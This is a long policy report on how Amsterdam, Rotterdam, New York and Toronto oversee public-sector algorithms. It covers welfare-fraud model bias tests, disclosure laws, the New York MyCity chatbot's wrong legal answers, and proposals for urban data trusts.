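Amsterdam started work on Smart Check in 2019 with its own data scientists and fraud investigators. They wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more of the applications with serious errors. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

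The team chose an explainable boosting machine, which works rather like a points table. It learns from past cases how many points to add or subtract for each value of an input. For example, a certain level of savings might add 0.3 points and a second address 0.5. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An official can see how much each input contributed. This is much harder with Rotterdam's trees, in which being a man could raise one person's score and lower another's.

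Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where an employee checked whether it needed investigation.

Amsterdam's training data was a weak point, as Rotterdam's had been. It came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model was therefore trained on a group with a far higher share of problem cases than the applicants it would later assess.

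### Bias tests and reweighting

A readable model lets staff see why it flagged a particular applicant, but not whether it wrongly flags some groups more often than others. To test for this bias, the city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

The results depend on how one measures fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

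| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. If the two groups differ in the share of applications that need investigation, no model that makes wrong flags can equalise all four measures. Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in a group. Officials reasoned that an unfounded investigation does harm and that every group should bear an equal share of that harm. The choice is defensible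 but political, and officials made it before the city council had heard of the project.

By the city's measure, the first version of the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before they automate a task. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

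The team then gave past applications from non-Western applicants less weight in training if they had deserved investigation and more weight if they had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and deserving investigation.

In tests after the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Full-time parents fared worse than before, a side effect the city missed because it had not tested for parenthood.

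### The advice of the clients' council

Amsterdam consulted widely on the project. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved it, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that represents welfare recipients, did not.

Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Council members persuaded the officials to use fewer variables and to drop age, but the council remained unconvinced after two further meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

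That figure slightly understates the model's purpose, since Smart Check also looked for honest errors that could leave people in debt. But the council's main objection was to scoring every applicant at all, which changing the variables could not resolve. The city followed the council's advice on the design but went ahead against its recommendation.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a group, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each smaller group also contains fewer cases, so unfairness is harder to detect.

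### The pilot and its end

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model was meant to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had. It was also hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation, although internal tests had suggested a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy.

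The model flagged too many applicants because the team had set the threshold of 0.56 using data full of problem cases. This was too low for ordinary applicants, and a higher threshold would have helped. Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction. Chance may account for part of it, because 1,600 applications produce only a limited number of wrong flags to compare.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

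In Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the public algorithm register's entry for Smart Check, the city states that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. Officials had some basis for both claims before the pilot. But the claims were still in the present tense when the city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink's decision. The entry marks the system as out of use but doesn't give the pilot's results, so readers might not understand why Amsterdam abandoned it.

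When the pilot ended, applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Stopping was still reasonable, since the model had not proved fairer or more effective than the staff it was meant to replace. But the city has done much less about its staff's bias than about the model's. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center.

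### What full access gives a city

Amsterdam could discover the fault because it had the model's scores, the results of the investigations and the applicants' personal details. It could stop using the model because the decision was its own, there was no contract to terminate, and the caseworkers still knew how to do the job. Access to the data also let the team try a correction, which worked on old applications but failed on new ones.

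The most useful part of this access was not the code but the data needed to calculate the share of applicants wrongly flagged in each group: whom the model flagged, what investigators found and which group each applicant belongs to. A city that buys a model already has the last two in its own records, and it can require the vendor to supply the first. It could therefore repeat Amsterdam's main test on a closed product, but it would need the training data or the vendor's help to repeat the reweighting.

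Outsiders can test a model without receiving personal records. Amsterdam ran the journalists' analyses on its own computers and sent back only totals for each group. Vendors and cities could use the same arrangement for audits. But it requires trust, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Amsterdam's experience partly supports the view that cities should build such models themselves to avoid the vendor problem, but Rotterdam's shows that owning a model is not enough. Rotterdam needed no vendor's permission after 2018, yet it used the model for about three more years. About 70 per cent of the variables in the 2017–2018 version were still in the model in 2020–2021. The city's code included a script to test whether the model selected some groups too often. Lighthouse Reports found that the city had never used the script, although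 officials said they had run similar tests.

When Rotterdam took over the model, it stopped depending on Accenture and began depending on its own staff, who had inherited a system they did not fully understand. The city also had to question its own claims about the model, without the distance that gives a buyer some reason to doubt a vendor's. Rotterdam's internal auditors approved of the precautions against bias, but an independent office challenged them in public. A city that builds its own model therefore still needs something like an audit right, held by people who do not answer to the department that uses the model.

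Rotterdam has since introduced new rules for its algorithms, but its audit office still called internal oversight weak in 2024. The office's director, Marjolein van Asselt, objected that officials rather than elected politicians were deciding which ethical risks were acceptable, Gemeente.nu reported. In its own review of the new rules, the city found that it did not yet know enough about how algorithms were managed and re-evaluated once in use.

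## New York's algorithm task force, reporting law and business chatbot

In August 2017, James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have required any agency using algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people to publish the source code. It would also have let residents enter their own data into the system and see the result. The bill would have made routine the kind of access that journalists got to Rotterdam's trained welfare model only when court action seemed possible.

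The testing rule was probably more valuable than the rule on source code, because source code reveals little about a system trained on examples. Under the testing rule, a resident who suspected that a system treated her neighbourhood unfairly could have entered the same details with two different addresses and compared the answers.

City officials objected mainly to publishing the code. They told the council that publication would breach contracts with vendors and discourage other companies from doing business with New York, and could help people attack or cheat the systems. The objection about contracts was fair for those already in force, but the city had agreed to those terms itself. The council could also have applied the bill only to new purchases, so that vendors knew the conditions before they bid.

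The council dropped both requirements and in December 2017 passed what became Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force to advise the mayor and the council. The task force had to recommend how a resident could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could find out whether a system disadvantaged people by race, age or disability, and what the city should do for those harmed. It also had to recommend which systems to cover, what to publish about them and whether to archive old ones.

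The city did not have to follow the task force's advice. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) notes at the front of its report that the city also did not have to disclose proprietary information. The objection about vendors' rights therefore weakened the original bill and then limited what the task force could demand to see.

### The dispute over a list of systems

Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018. Of the 20 members listed in its report, nine worked for the city, including all three chairs. The others included computer scientists, civil rights lawyers and the head of a technology industry association.

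Members from outside the government asked for a list of the systems that agencies used, or at least some examples to study. Two of these members were Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in machine learning. In April 2019, almost a year after the appointments, they told the City Council that they still had not received this information and warned that the task force could not make credible recommendations without it.

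The city answered that nobody could list automated decision systems before agreeing on what they were. Local Law 49 defined them as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make decisions or help make them. Read literally, this definition covers a spreadsheet that adds up overtime. The task force wrote that the definition was hard to work with and included a potentially unmanageable number of tools.

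The problem of definition was real, but it was a poor reason to withhold tools that any sensible definition would cover. The city's own list for 2025, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), includes 20 tools that were already in use by the end of May 2018, among them three obvious cases. The police had used face recognition since 2011. Since 2012, a points-based questionnaire had helped decide which households at risk of homelessness got financial help. In the month the task force was appointed, the child welfare agency began using a model that ranks investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child.

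The lack of examples also made the definition much harder to settle, because members had to debate it in the abstract. With examples, they could have asked what a parent should be told about a score from the child welfare model, who should test the model for bias and how often. They could then have asked whether the same rules made sense for the overtime spreadsheet.

The task force held more than a dozen formal meetings and collected over 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. City officials briefed it on purchasing, privacy, administrative hearings and the enforcement of human rights law. These briefings gave useful background on how the government worked but did not explain how any particular system treated people.

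### The official report and the shadow report

In November 2019 the task force recommended a central office to guide agencies. The office would write guidelines on which systems to examine first, based on factors such as the use of personal data, how easy the system is to explain, and its possible effects on a person's liberty or finances. These sensible criteria avoid the argument over spreadsheets, because an agency can examine spreadsheets last.

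The rest of the report is mostly vague because, as the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force explains, members included only what they could agree on. This sometimes meant choosing "more generalized recommendations" over specific ones. An agency with a seat on the task force could therefore keep out a rule it disliked by not agreeing to it.

The task force's recommendations were especially vague on purchasing. It wanted the central office to write "best practices" on procurement, which agencies "should be encouraged" to consult early and often. It did not propose any contract clauses, questions for bidders or requirements for vendors.

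Critics of the task force published their own account, *Confronting Black Boxes*, in December 2019. This shadow report from the AI Now Institute drew on work by researchers and advocates who had followed the task force. Meredith Whittaker, one of the institute's founders, had served on the task force. The shadow report was much more concrete about contracts than the task force's own report. It recommended that agencies assess a system's likely effects before acquiring it and that vendors give up trade-secret claims that would prevent public scrutiny.

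The first of these proposals would have cost the city little. Before it signs, an agency can still choose another vendor or buy nothing, so a bad assessment can still affect the decision. A full waiver of trade secrets is more ambitious, and some vendors would have refused to bid. Amsterdam was then drafting a compromise that New York could have used, which allows a vendor to show its code to an independent auditor instead of the city.

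De Blasio followed the official report and created a post to oversee algorithms. His successor, Eric Adams, gave the work to a new Office of Technology and Innovation in 2022. The city now had a place to send questions about algorithms, but the shadow report's contract proposals did not become binding rules.

### What Local Law 35 requires

The council returned to the subject in December 2021 by passing Local Law 35, which took effect in January 2022 after the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it. The law makes disclosure compulsory, which it was not for the early registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam. Every agency must report each year any algorithmic tool it has used even once, and the city publishes the results.

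New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022) sets out what each agency must provide:

- the tool's name, with a brief description and its purpose
- the type of data it collects or analyses, and where the data comes from
- how the agency uses the results
- whether a vendor took part in developing or running the tool, what the vendor did, and its name "when feasible"
- the month and year of first use, if known

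The law lets agencies withhold information if disclosure would break another law, endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. It has no general exception for proprietary information, which is an improvement on Local Law 49. But it requires agencies to name vendors only "when feasible", so an agency could still withhold a vendor's name.

The list of required facts also omits most of what one would need to judge a purchase. At a council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard of the technology office confirmed that agencies need not report the price, contract length or subcontractors. The exchange appears in *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024) on citymeetings.nyc, which publishes transcripts of city hearings. Foard said the reason was that agencies work with vendors in too many different ways for one set of questions. That may be true of subcontracting,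 but every paid contract has a price and an end date. A councillor who knew the end date could ask for better terms before the renewal.

The law also has no provisions on error rates, tests for bias or the city's right to demand a repair. It does not require an impact assessment either, so an agency can comply fully without knowing whether its tool works.

The definition is narrower than the one that troubled the task force. The technology office divides it into three conditions: a tool must analyse data with machine learning or a similar method, help make decisions, and materially affect the public. This excludes the overtime spreadsheet and, according to the office's guidance, an automated application form that applies fixed legal criteria to decide who may get a benefit.

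That exclusion is a mistake, or at least a large gap. If a programmer enters the wrong income limit, such a form could wrongly turn away thousands of families without appearing on the public list. Amsterdam's contract terms for algorithms avoid this problem by covering software that follows simple rules as well as software that learns.

Agencies decide which of their tools qualify. The technology office helps them and edits the entries, but Foard told the council that identifying the tools is the agencies' obligation, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). Local Law 35 sets no penalty for omitting a tool. The council has since described compliance as inconsistent, Government Technology reported.

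### The 86 tools in the list for 2025

The city published its fourth list under the law in March 2026. It includes 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) calls New York one of only a few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use, though City & State (2026) reports that critics consider the list imperfect.

The increase partly reflects better reporting. Of the 86 tools, 28 were first used in 2025 and 58 were older, but the previous year's list contained only 55. At least three older tools were therefore almost certainly missing from that list.

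It also reflects a broad view of what belongs on the list. The environmental agency reported using Google's Gemini once, to help draw the icon for an app about noise. Several offices listed Zoom's automatic captions. The health department's 17 entries are mostly laboratory programs that compare the genomes of bacteria and viruses. Too many entries are better than too few, but the minor ones make it harder to find significant ones, such as the model that ranks child abuse investigations.

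Of the 86 entries, 60 name a vendor or another outside partner, or withhold its name. The other 26 list none. How much the city bought is harder to determine, because the categories for a vendor's role overlap:

| Vendor's role, as the agency reported it | Entries |
|---|---|
| Purchase or paid pilot, alone or with other roles | 20 |
| Professional services, without a reported purchase | 14 |
| Only a free arrangement or a publicly available product | 26 |
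| No vendor | 26 |

The 20 reported purchases are a minimum, because some entries class paid products or services as something else. Blenderbox has a five-year contract for the system that matches children to schools, but the entry describes the company's role only as professional services. One entry for Microsoft's Copilot mentions paid licences but classes the product only as publicly available.

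The 26 tools in the third row are a problem for any city that hopes to control AI through its contracts. Two offices that answer to the mayor use the free version of Canva, a design program, and according to the list, neither has a contract with the company. The youth department uses ChatGPT, which the list also describes as freely available. If such a product changes or gives bad results, the agency can stop using it but has no negotiated terms to enforce. The social services department uses a contract held by New York State for software that helps it recover medical costs from people who win injury claims, so it would probably need the state's help to demand a change.

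Microsoft appears in 13 entries, from chatbots to meeting transcripts. That gives the city some reason to negotiate one set of AI terms with Microsoft for all city agencies. It also makes a threat to drop Microsoft less believable, since the city would have to replace so much else.

The entries are much more informative about tools the city built itself. The child welfare agency reports that it trained its model for ranking investigations on about 815,000 past observations from 2012 to 2022, and tested it on another 205,000. Most of the 60 entries with an outside partner describe the training data only as proprietary, including those for the police's face recognition and gunshot detection software. The law requires agencies to describe the data that a tool collects or analyses, but agencies can't report what their contracts didn't require vendors to tell them.

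Contracts can keep a vendor's name off the list. Three entries give the name as "not disclosable". One is for a cybersecurity tool at the environmental agency, which reasonably fears that naming the vendor would help attackers. The other two are for face recognition tools at the fire department and the Department of Investigation, and both mention confidentiality agreements with the vendors. Local Law 35 does not list such agreements among the grounds for withholding information. The agencies may have relied on the qualifier "when feasible", or may have had a safety reason that they did not publish. The police named the vendor of their own face recognition software, so this kind of tool does not always require secrecy about the vendor.

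In 2024 the technology office acknowledged that reporting might differ between agencies because of contractual or other obligations, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's role in standardizing Local Law 35 responses* (2024). A city that passes a disclosure law therefore needs to stop its agencies from signing confidentiality clauses that conflict with that law.

A few well-known systems are missing. The police list three tools but not their licence plate readers or the Domain Awareness System, a network built with Microsoft that combines cameras and databases. The transport department lists one system for traffic signals but not the speed cameras that lead to fines. Agencies are probably applying the three conditions differently. Each department could argue that its missing systems don't meet all three, but the environmental agency listed cameras that detect loud vehicles and try to read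 their plates.

The housing department reports no tools, although it developed a model that scores buildings by the risk that landlords will harass their tenants. The model is on the list only because a unit in social services uses the scores to decide which doors to knock on. The public lost little information in this case, but the model would not have appeared if the housing department had been its only user.

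A driver fined for noise can learn from the list that the vendor is Intelligent Instruments, that its software identifies the type of noise and tries to read the plate, and that city staff review the recordings before deciding on a summons. She would then know to ask for the recording. The list does not show how often the software confuses two cars or whether the city could make the company fix it.

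The entry on school matching is more encouraging about contracts. The education department plans to run the system itself by the end of Blenderbox's five-year contract, and its staff have begun taking over maintenance. If they finish, the department could change the software without renewing the contract, which would protect against lock-in better than anything Local Law 35 requires.

The technology office has also improved the list in response to sessions with residents held in Queens libraries in the summer of 2025. It asked agencies for more detail on data and vendors, and added questions about how independently each tool acts and how often staff use it. There is no sign that the sessions changed any of the tools on the list.

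### The MyCity chatbot

The city has since switched off the best-known tool on the list, the MyCity chatbot. Adams's administration introduced it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about permits, licences and regulations. It ran on Microsoft's cloud with a language model from OpenAI, and the consulting firm EY provided professional services. The chatbot generated its own answers, based mainly on the city's web pages.

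In March 2024 the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that many of the chatbot's answers were wrong. It told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*. Both practices are illegal in New York. A landlord who followed the advice could have faced a complaint to the city's human rights commission.

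Despite whatever checks it made, the city launched a chatbot that failed on basic points of housing and employment law. A city lawyer could have written fifty questions on such points in an afternoon, put them to the chatbot and marked the answers. The city could have made a minimum score a condition of launch and of part of the payment, and repeated the test each time Microsoft or OpenAI changed the model.

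Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. The city called it a trial version and gave users stronger warnings not to treat its answers as legal advice. Adams argued that improvements would make it the best chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. Stoyanovich, the former task force member, called the decision to leave it up "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

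Adams was right that early versions of software have faults and that a public trial can help find them. But a small shop owner who asks the government about the law has little reason to doubt the answer, and a warning does not help much when the tool is meant to explain regulations. The city could have continued the trial with its own staff and offered the public only links to the relevant pages.

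The city instead expanded the chatbot in 2025, adding articles from 311, its general information service, so that it could answer questions on many more subjects. The chatbot's entry in the list for that year describes this expansion but not the wrong answers. Local Law 35 does not require agencies to report errors, so an agency can describe a tool with a public record of bad advice in the same neutral terms as any other.

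The improvements had not solved the problem by the end of 2025. The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, found in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The audit covered all of MyCity, a website meant to bring city services together, on which the city had spent $100 million. It concluded that the technology office had managed the project and the contracts poorly.

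The chatbot accounted for only a small part of that sum. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor on 1 January 2026, put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and its maintenance cost was unclear. Because prices were missing from the Local Law 35 reports, nobody outside the administration could easily look up what the chatbot cost, even after it had become notorious.

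Mamdani announced in late January that he would end the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". He presented it as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, but conceded that the savings would hardly reduce the gap. The city shut the chatbot down in February 2026, almost two years after the journalists published their tests.

The shutdown is weak evidence for control through contracts. Journalists discovered the chatbot's wrong answers, and it stayed online until a new mayor, who had no reason to defend it, was looking for savings. There is no public sign that the city withheld money from Microsoft or EY, claimed damages or set either company a deadline to correct the answers. The city could have switched the chatbot off in April 2024.

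It is also unclear which company the city could have held responsible. A wrong answer might come from OpenAI's model, Microsoft's search through the city's pages, EY's work or a badly written page, so each firm could blame another part of the system. A better contract would make one company answerable for the accuracy of the finished service, though that company would probably charge more for taking the risk.

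The city already had a chatbot design that would have been safer for questions of law. Since 2020 its youth department has run a chatbot, also built with Microsoft software, that can only give answers written by staff. It handles about 2,100 requests a day. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, and it can't answer questions that staff didn't foresee, but it can't invent a rule about tips.

Some critics blamed the MyCity project's reliance on outside contractors. In July 2026 Mamdani launched a "Public Interest Technology Crew" to build digital services for the city (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026). City developers can correct a fault without negotiating with a vendor. They would still need someone to test their work, as Rotterdam found with the welfare model it had taken over.

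### New laws since November 2025

On 25 November 2025 the City Council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted them as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. The council's technology chair, Jennifer Gutiérrez, complained in a statement from the New York City Council (2025) that "vendors ran ahead while government stood still".

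The main bill, Introduction 199, would create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office would assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out "corrective action", according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking site. Introduction 926 provides for common standards on fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. Introduction 1024 requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council's *City Council establishes new AI oversight office, other AI initiatives* (2025).

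Together these bills would fill most of the gaps in Local Law 35. Someone other than the agency would examine a tool, and residents would have somewhere to take complaints. Journalists could also compare the published list of assessed systems with the agencies' annual reports and ask why a tool appeared in only one of them.

The standards in Introduction 926 would apply when agencies procure AI as well as when they develop or use it. But like Barcelona's protocol, the bills would bind a vendor only through its contract, and existing contracts might not require vendors to comply. If the office ordered a correction that a vendor had never agreed to make, the agency would have to pay for it, persuade the vendor to make it, or stop using the tool.

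Timing is another weakness of Introduction 199. It requires an assessment before deployment, which can be months after the city has signed the contract. An agency that has already paid for a system will be reluctant to accept that it shouldn't use it. The shadow report's 2019 proposal, to assess a system before the city acquires it, would work better. Until the rules require that, an agency could protect itself with a contract clause that lets it cancel without penalty if the system fails the assessment.

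It is uncertain whether the GUARD Act is in force. The council approved Introduction 199 by 48 votes to 0, and a New York bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. That period ended around Christmas 2025, but intro.nyc lists the bill as waiting on the mayor's desk and records nothing after the council's vote. The entry may be out of date, but there is no clear evidence that the new office has opened.

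In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won proposed a bill to create an AI oversight office that would act against businesses whose AI discriminates against consumers. Harmalkar wrote in *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* that New York could become the first American city with its own office of this kind, which adds to the doubt that one was already operating in city hall. The bill followed a 2025 state audit of how the city protects job applicants from discriminatory AI. It covers private companies' use of AI, not the city's own purchases.

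One recent measure, Local Law 25 of 2026, is certainly law. It orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The council passed it on 18 December 2025, and the mayor returned it unsigned on 20 January, according to the New York City Council (2026). The study may lead to better rules later, but the law does not change what a vendor must promise the city.

City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Mamdani faced calls both to use more AI in government and to restrict it. Without council action, his administration could refuse confidentiality clauses that hide a vendor's name, publish the price and end date of each AI contract, and require a scored test before any chatbot answers questions about the law.

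## Data trusts and shared data rules in Toronto, Barcelona and Hamburg

In New York, agencies and their vendors decide between themselves who may use the data behind an algorithmic tool. A data trust would give that decision to an independent body with duties to the people the data is about. A company proposed a data trust for a district of Toronto. Barcelona tested tools that let residents decide for themselves who may use their data, and Hamburg looked for ways to get private companies to share data.

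### How a data trust works

Suppose a city lets a company rent out electric scooters, and every trip produces a record of where and when it began and ended. As a condition of the company's permit, the city requires it to give these records to a data trust. The city could set the same condition when it buys a system, as long as it tells bidders in advance.

The trustees then decide who may use the records and on what terms. They might give a university the number of trips on each street but turn down an insurer that wants to know which customers ride at night. If it is a legal trust, the trustees have a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the beneficiaries, here the residents, and not in their own interest or that of the company or the city. The residents can go to court if the trustees breach this duty.

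Many schemes called data trusts would not meet that definition. Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, reports doubts that anyone can transfer data to trustees the way an owner transfers a house. Critics also doubted that a data trust for the general public would fit Canadian law on charitable trusts. Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sat on the panel that advised Toronto's waterfront agency on digital matters.

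A data commons is a shared pool of data for which the community concerned collectively sets the rules. It is looser than a data trust and may have no trustee to sue. A data ownership clause is simpler than either because it gives the rights to the city, which then decides alone. If the police asked for the scooter records, a city that owned them could hand them over, within the limits of privacy law, while independent trustees could refuse. But residents can vote out a city government, which they can't do with a board of trustees.

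### Quayside and the search for a partner

Quayside is a 12-acre site in Toronto's old port. Waterfront Toronto, rather than the city, ran the project there. The federal, provincial and city governments created this non-profit corporation in 2001 to redevelop the shoreline. The City of Toronto says it owned only about 1.5 acres of the site.

Waterfront Toronto published its call for bids, *Innovation and Funding Partner for the Quayside Development Opportunity* (2017), on 17 March 2017. Bidders had until 27 April, a short deadline that Ontario's auditor general later criticised. Waterfront Toronto chose Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Scassa dates the choice to May, and the two sides signed a first agreement on 16 October.

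Waterfront Toronto was looking for a partner to help plan and pay for a new kind of district, so it had no finished product to write requirements for. In an ordinary tender, the buyer states its conditions while several vendors are still competing. In Toronto, the winner drafted the data rules after it was selected, and nobody had yet settled who would control data from the streets. Many people in Toronto assumed that the city would.

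A second contract, published as Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement* (2020), followed on 31 July 2018. It covered only the planning phase, for which Sidewalk Labs provided money. Its principles included a promise to "explore novel forms of data governance", such as an independent trust in which residents would be represented and which "could carry a fiduciary responsibility". Neither side had to create a trust, and the agreement left data ownership to the later master plan.

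### The civic data trust of October 2018

Three months later, Sidewalk Labs presented a design to the advisory panel. Its *Digital Governance Proposals for DSAP Consultation* (2018) proposed a "civic data trust" to control "urban data", meaning data anyone collected in the physical space of Quayside. That space included streets, parks, shops, lobbies, and even flats where a landlord had installed the sensors. Sidewalk Labs would be subject to the same rules as everyone else.

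One of Sidewalk Labs' examples was a set of traffic lights that use computer vision to track the paths and speeds of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Before installing them, the company would file an assessment of their purpose, data, risks and benefits. If the software removed identifying details immediately and the data was freely available to everyone, the company might be able to certify the application itself. Otherwise the trust would review it. The trust would publish the assessment and mark the lights on a public map. It could later audit their use and remove them if it found a violation.

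The proposed trust would have covered more of the steps of oversight than the algorithm registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam do. It would have known about a system before it started, and could have attached conditions or had the devices taken down. The draft assessment form also included questions on whether an algorithm might affect individuals and whether the data could lead to some groups being treated differently. The weak point was self-certification, because a company that thinks its own system is harmless is the least likely to look for harm.

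The company also hadn't decided what legal powers the trust would have beyond removing devices. It cited Barcelona and Estonia as places with "variations of data trusts", which stretches the term a good deal. By the company's own description, Barcelona's chief data officer manages a pool of the city's data. That official works for the city, so nobody independent can refuse a request from city hall.

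### The dispute over identifiable data

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk Labs, wanted every sensor to strip out identifying details as soon as it collected them, because people in a street can't consent to being recorded. StateScoop's *Sidewalk Toronto project loses privacy expert over data anonymization policy* quotes her as saying, "It has to, automatically, be de-identified at source". Sidewalk Labs promised to do this with its own data but said it could not guarantee that other companies would. Cavoukian resigned on 19 October 2018, according to Enterprise IoT Insights' *‘No one owns urban data’, says Google, as privacy commissioner quits Sidewalk* (2018).

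In another of the company's examples, a start-up films a park to learn how people use it, and the trust approves the cameras on condition that the start-up deletes the footage after seven days. Under Cavoukian's rule, the start-up could have kept counts of people and the paths they took, but no footage in which anyone was recognisable. Her rule seems better for a public park because no trustee has to judge each case, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at what a device stores.

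Kristina Verner, a vice-president of Waterfront Toronto, told Canadian parliamentarians that the agency later made a firm commitment to de-identify data at source, after talking to Cavoukian. She said the main question had been whether "at source" meant the point of collection or the first point of storage or processing, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Scassa explains that critics doubted de-identification works when a company can combine many data sets. They also worried that even anonymous data on behaviour could be used against a neighbourhood or a group.

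### The Urban Data Trust and its critics

Sidewalk Labs published its master plan on 24 June 2019. The plan covered 190 acres, almost sixteen times the size of Quayside. In its chapter on data, *Digital Innovation*, the civic data trust became an "Urban Data Trust", and the company clarified that it did not mean a trust in the legal sense. The new body would start as a non-profit with a board of five, including a community representative and a business representative, and might become a public agency later.

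The trust's powers would have come from contracts. Anyone who wanted to collect urban data would have had to sign an agreement with it, pay a fee and accept audits. Scassa thought the trust was unlikely to have any special means of enforcement, because no statute would have created it. A city enforcing its own contract terms has the same limit but can withhold payment, whereas the trust would have had to remove a sensor or go to court.

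Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Brian Beamish, made the most thorough criticism from a public official in *Sidewalk Labs' Proposal* (24 September 2019). He called the aim of going beyond existing privacy law laudable, but pointed out that residents would have no contract with the trust, so it was unclear how they could challenge its decisions. The trust could also approve a project that his office later found illegal.

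Beamish also objected that the city would need a non-profit's permission to collect data in its own streets. If Toronto's elected council had decided to put sensors on lampposts throughout the city, the trust could have refused them in this one district. A trust is supposed to be able to refuse a city's request, but a veto over an elected council is hard to defend when a company proposed the trust and no legislature approved it.

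The definition of urban data was too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. Scassa notes that an environmentalist measuring air quality or a garage owner who wanted a security camera would have needed approval. Yet the definition left out "transaction data", which people provide through apps, websites and service contracts. Beamish gave the example of a travel app that combines public and private transport. It could show everywhere a user goes in the district, and the trust would probably have had no authority over it.

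Sidewalk Labs argued that app users had agreed to provide their data, and that a local body could hardly govern data that isn't tied to a place. The second point is fair for a shopping website but not for an app that plans trips through Quayside. Beamish added that consent means little when one company provides several services that residents can't easily avoid. Sidewalk Labs promised to follow its own guidelines for transaction data, but no independent body would have enforced them.

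It is fair to object that a vendor was designing its own overseer. Sidewalk Labs would probably have been one of the trust's most frequent applicants, and it had drafted the definition, the exceptions, the review process and the make-up of the board. This doesn't prove bad faith, because nobody else had produced a full design and the company accepted duties that the law did not impose. Still, the residents and public bodies with a stake in the data should have helped write the proposal, instead of only commenting on a finished one. The Toronto Board of Trade, a business group, had suggested giving the job to the public library.

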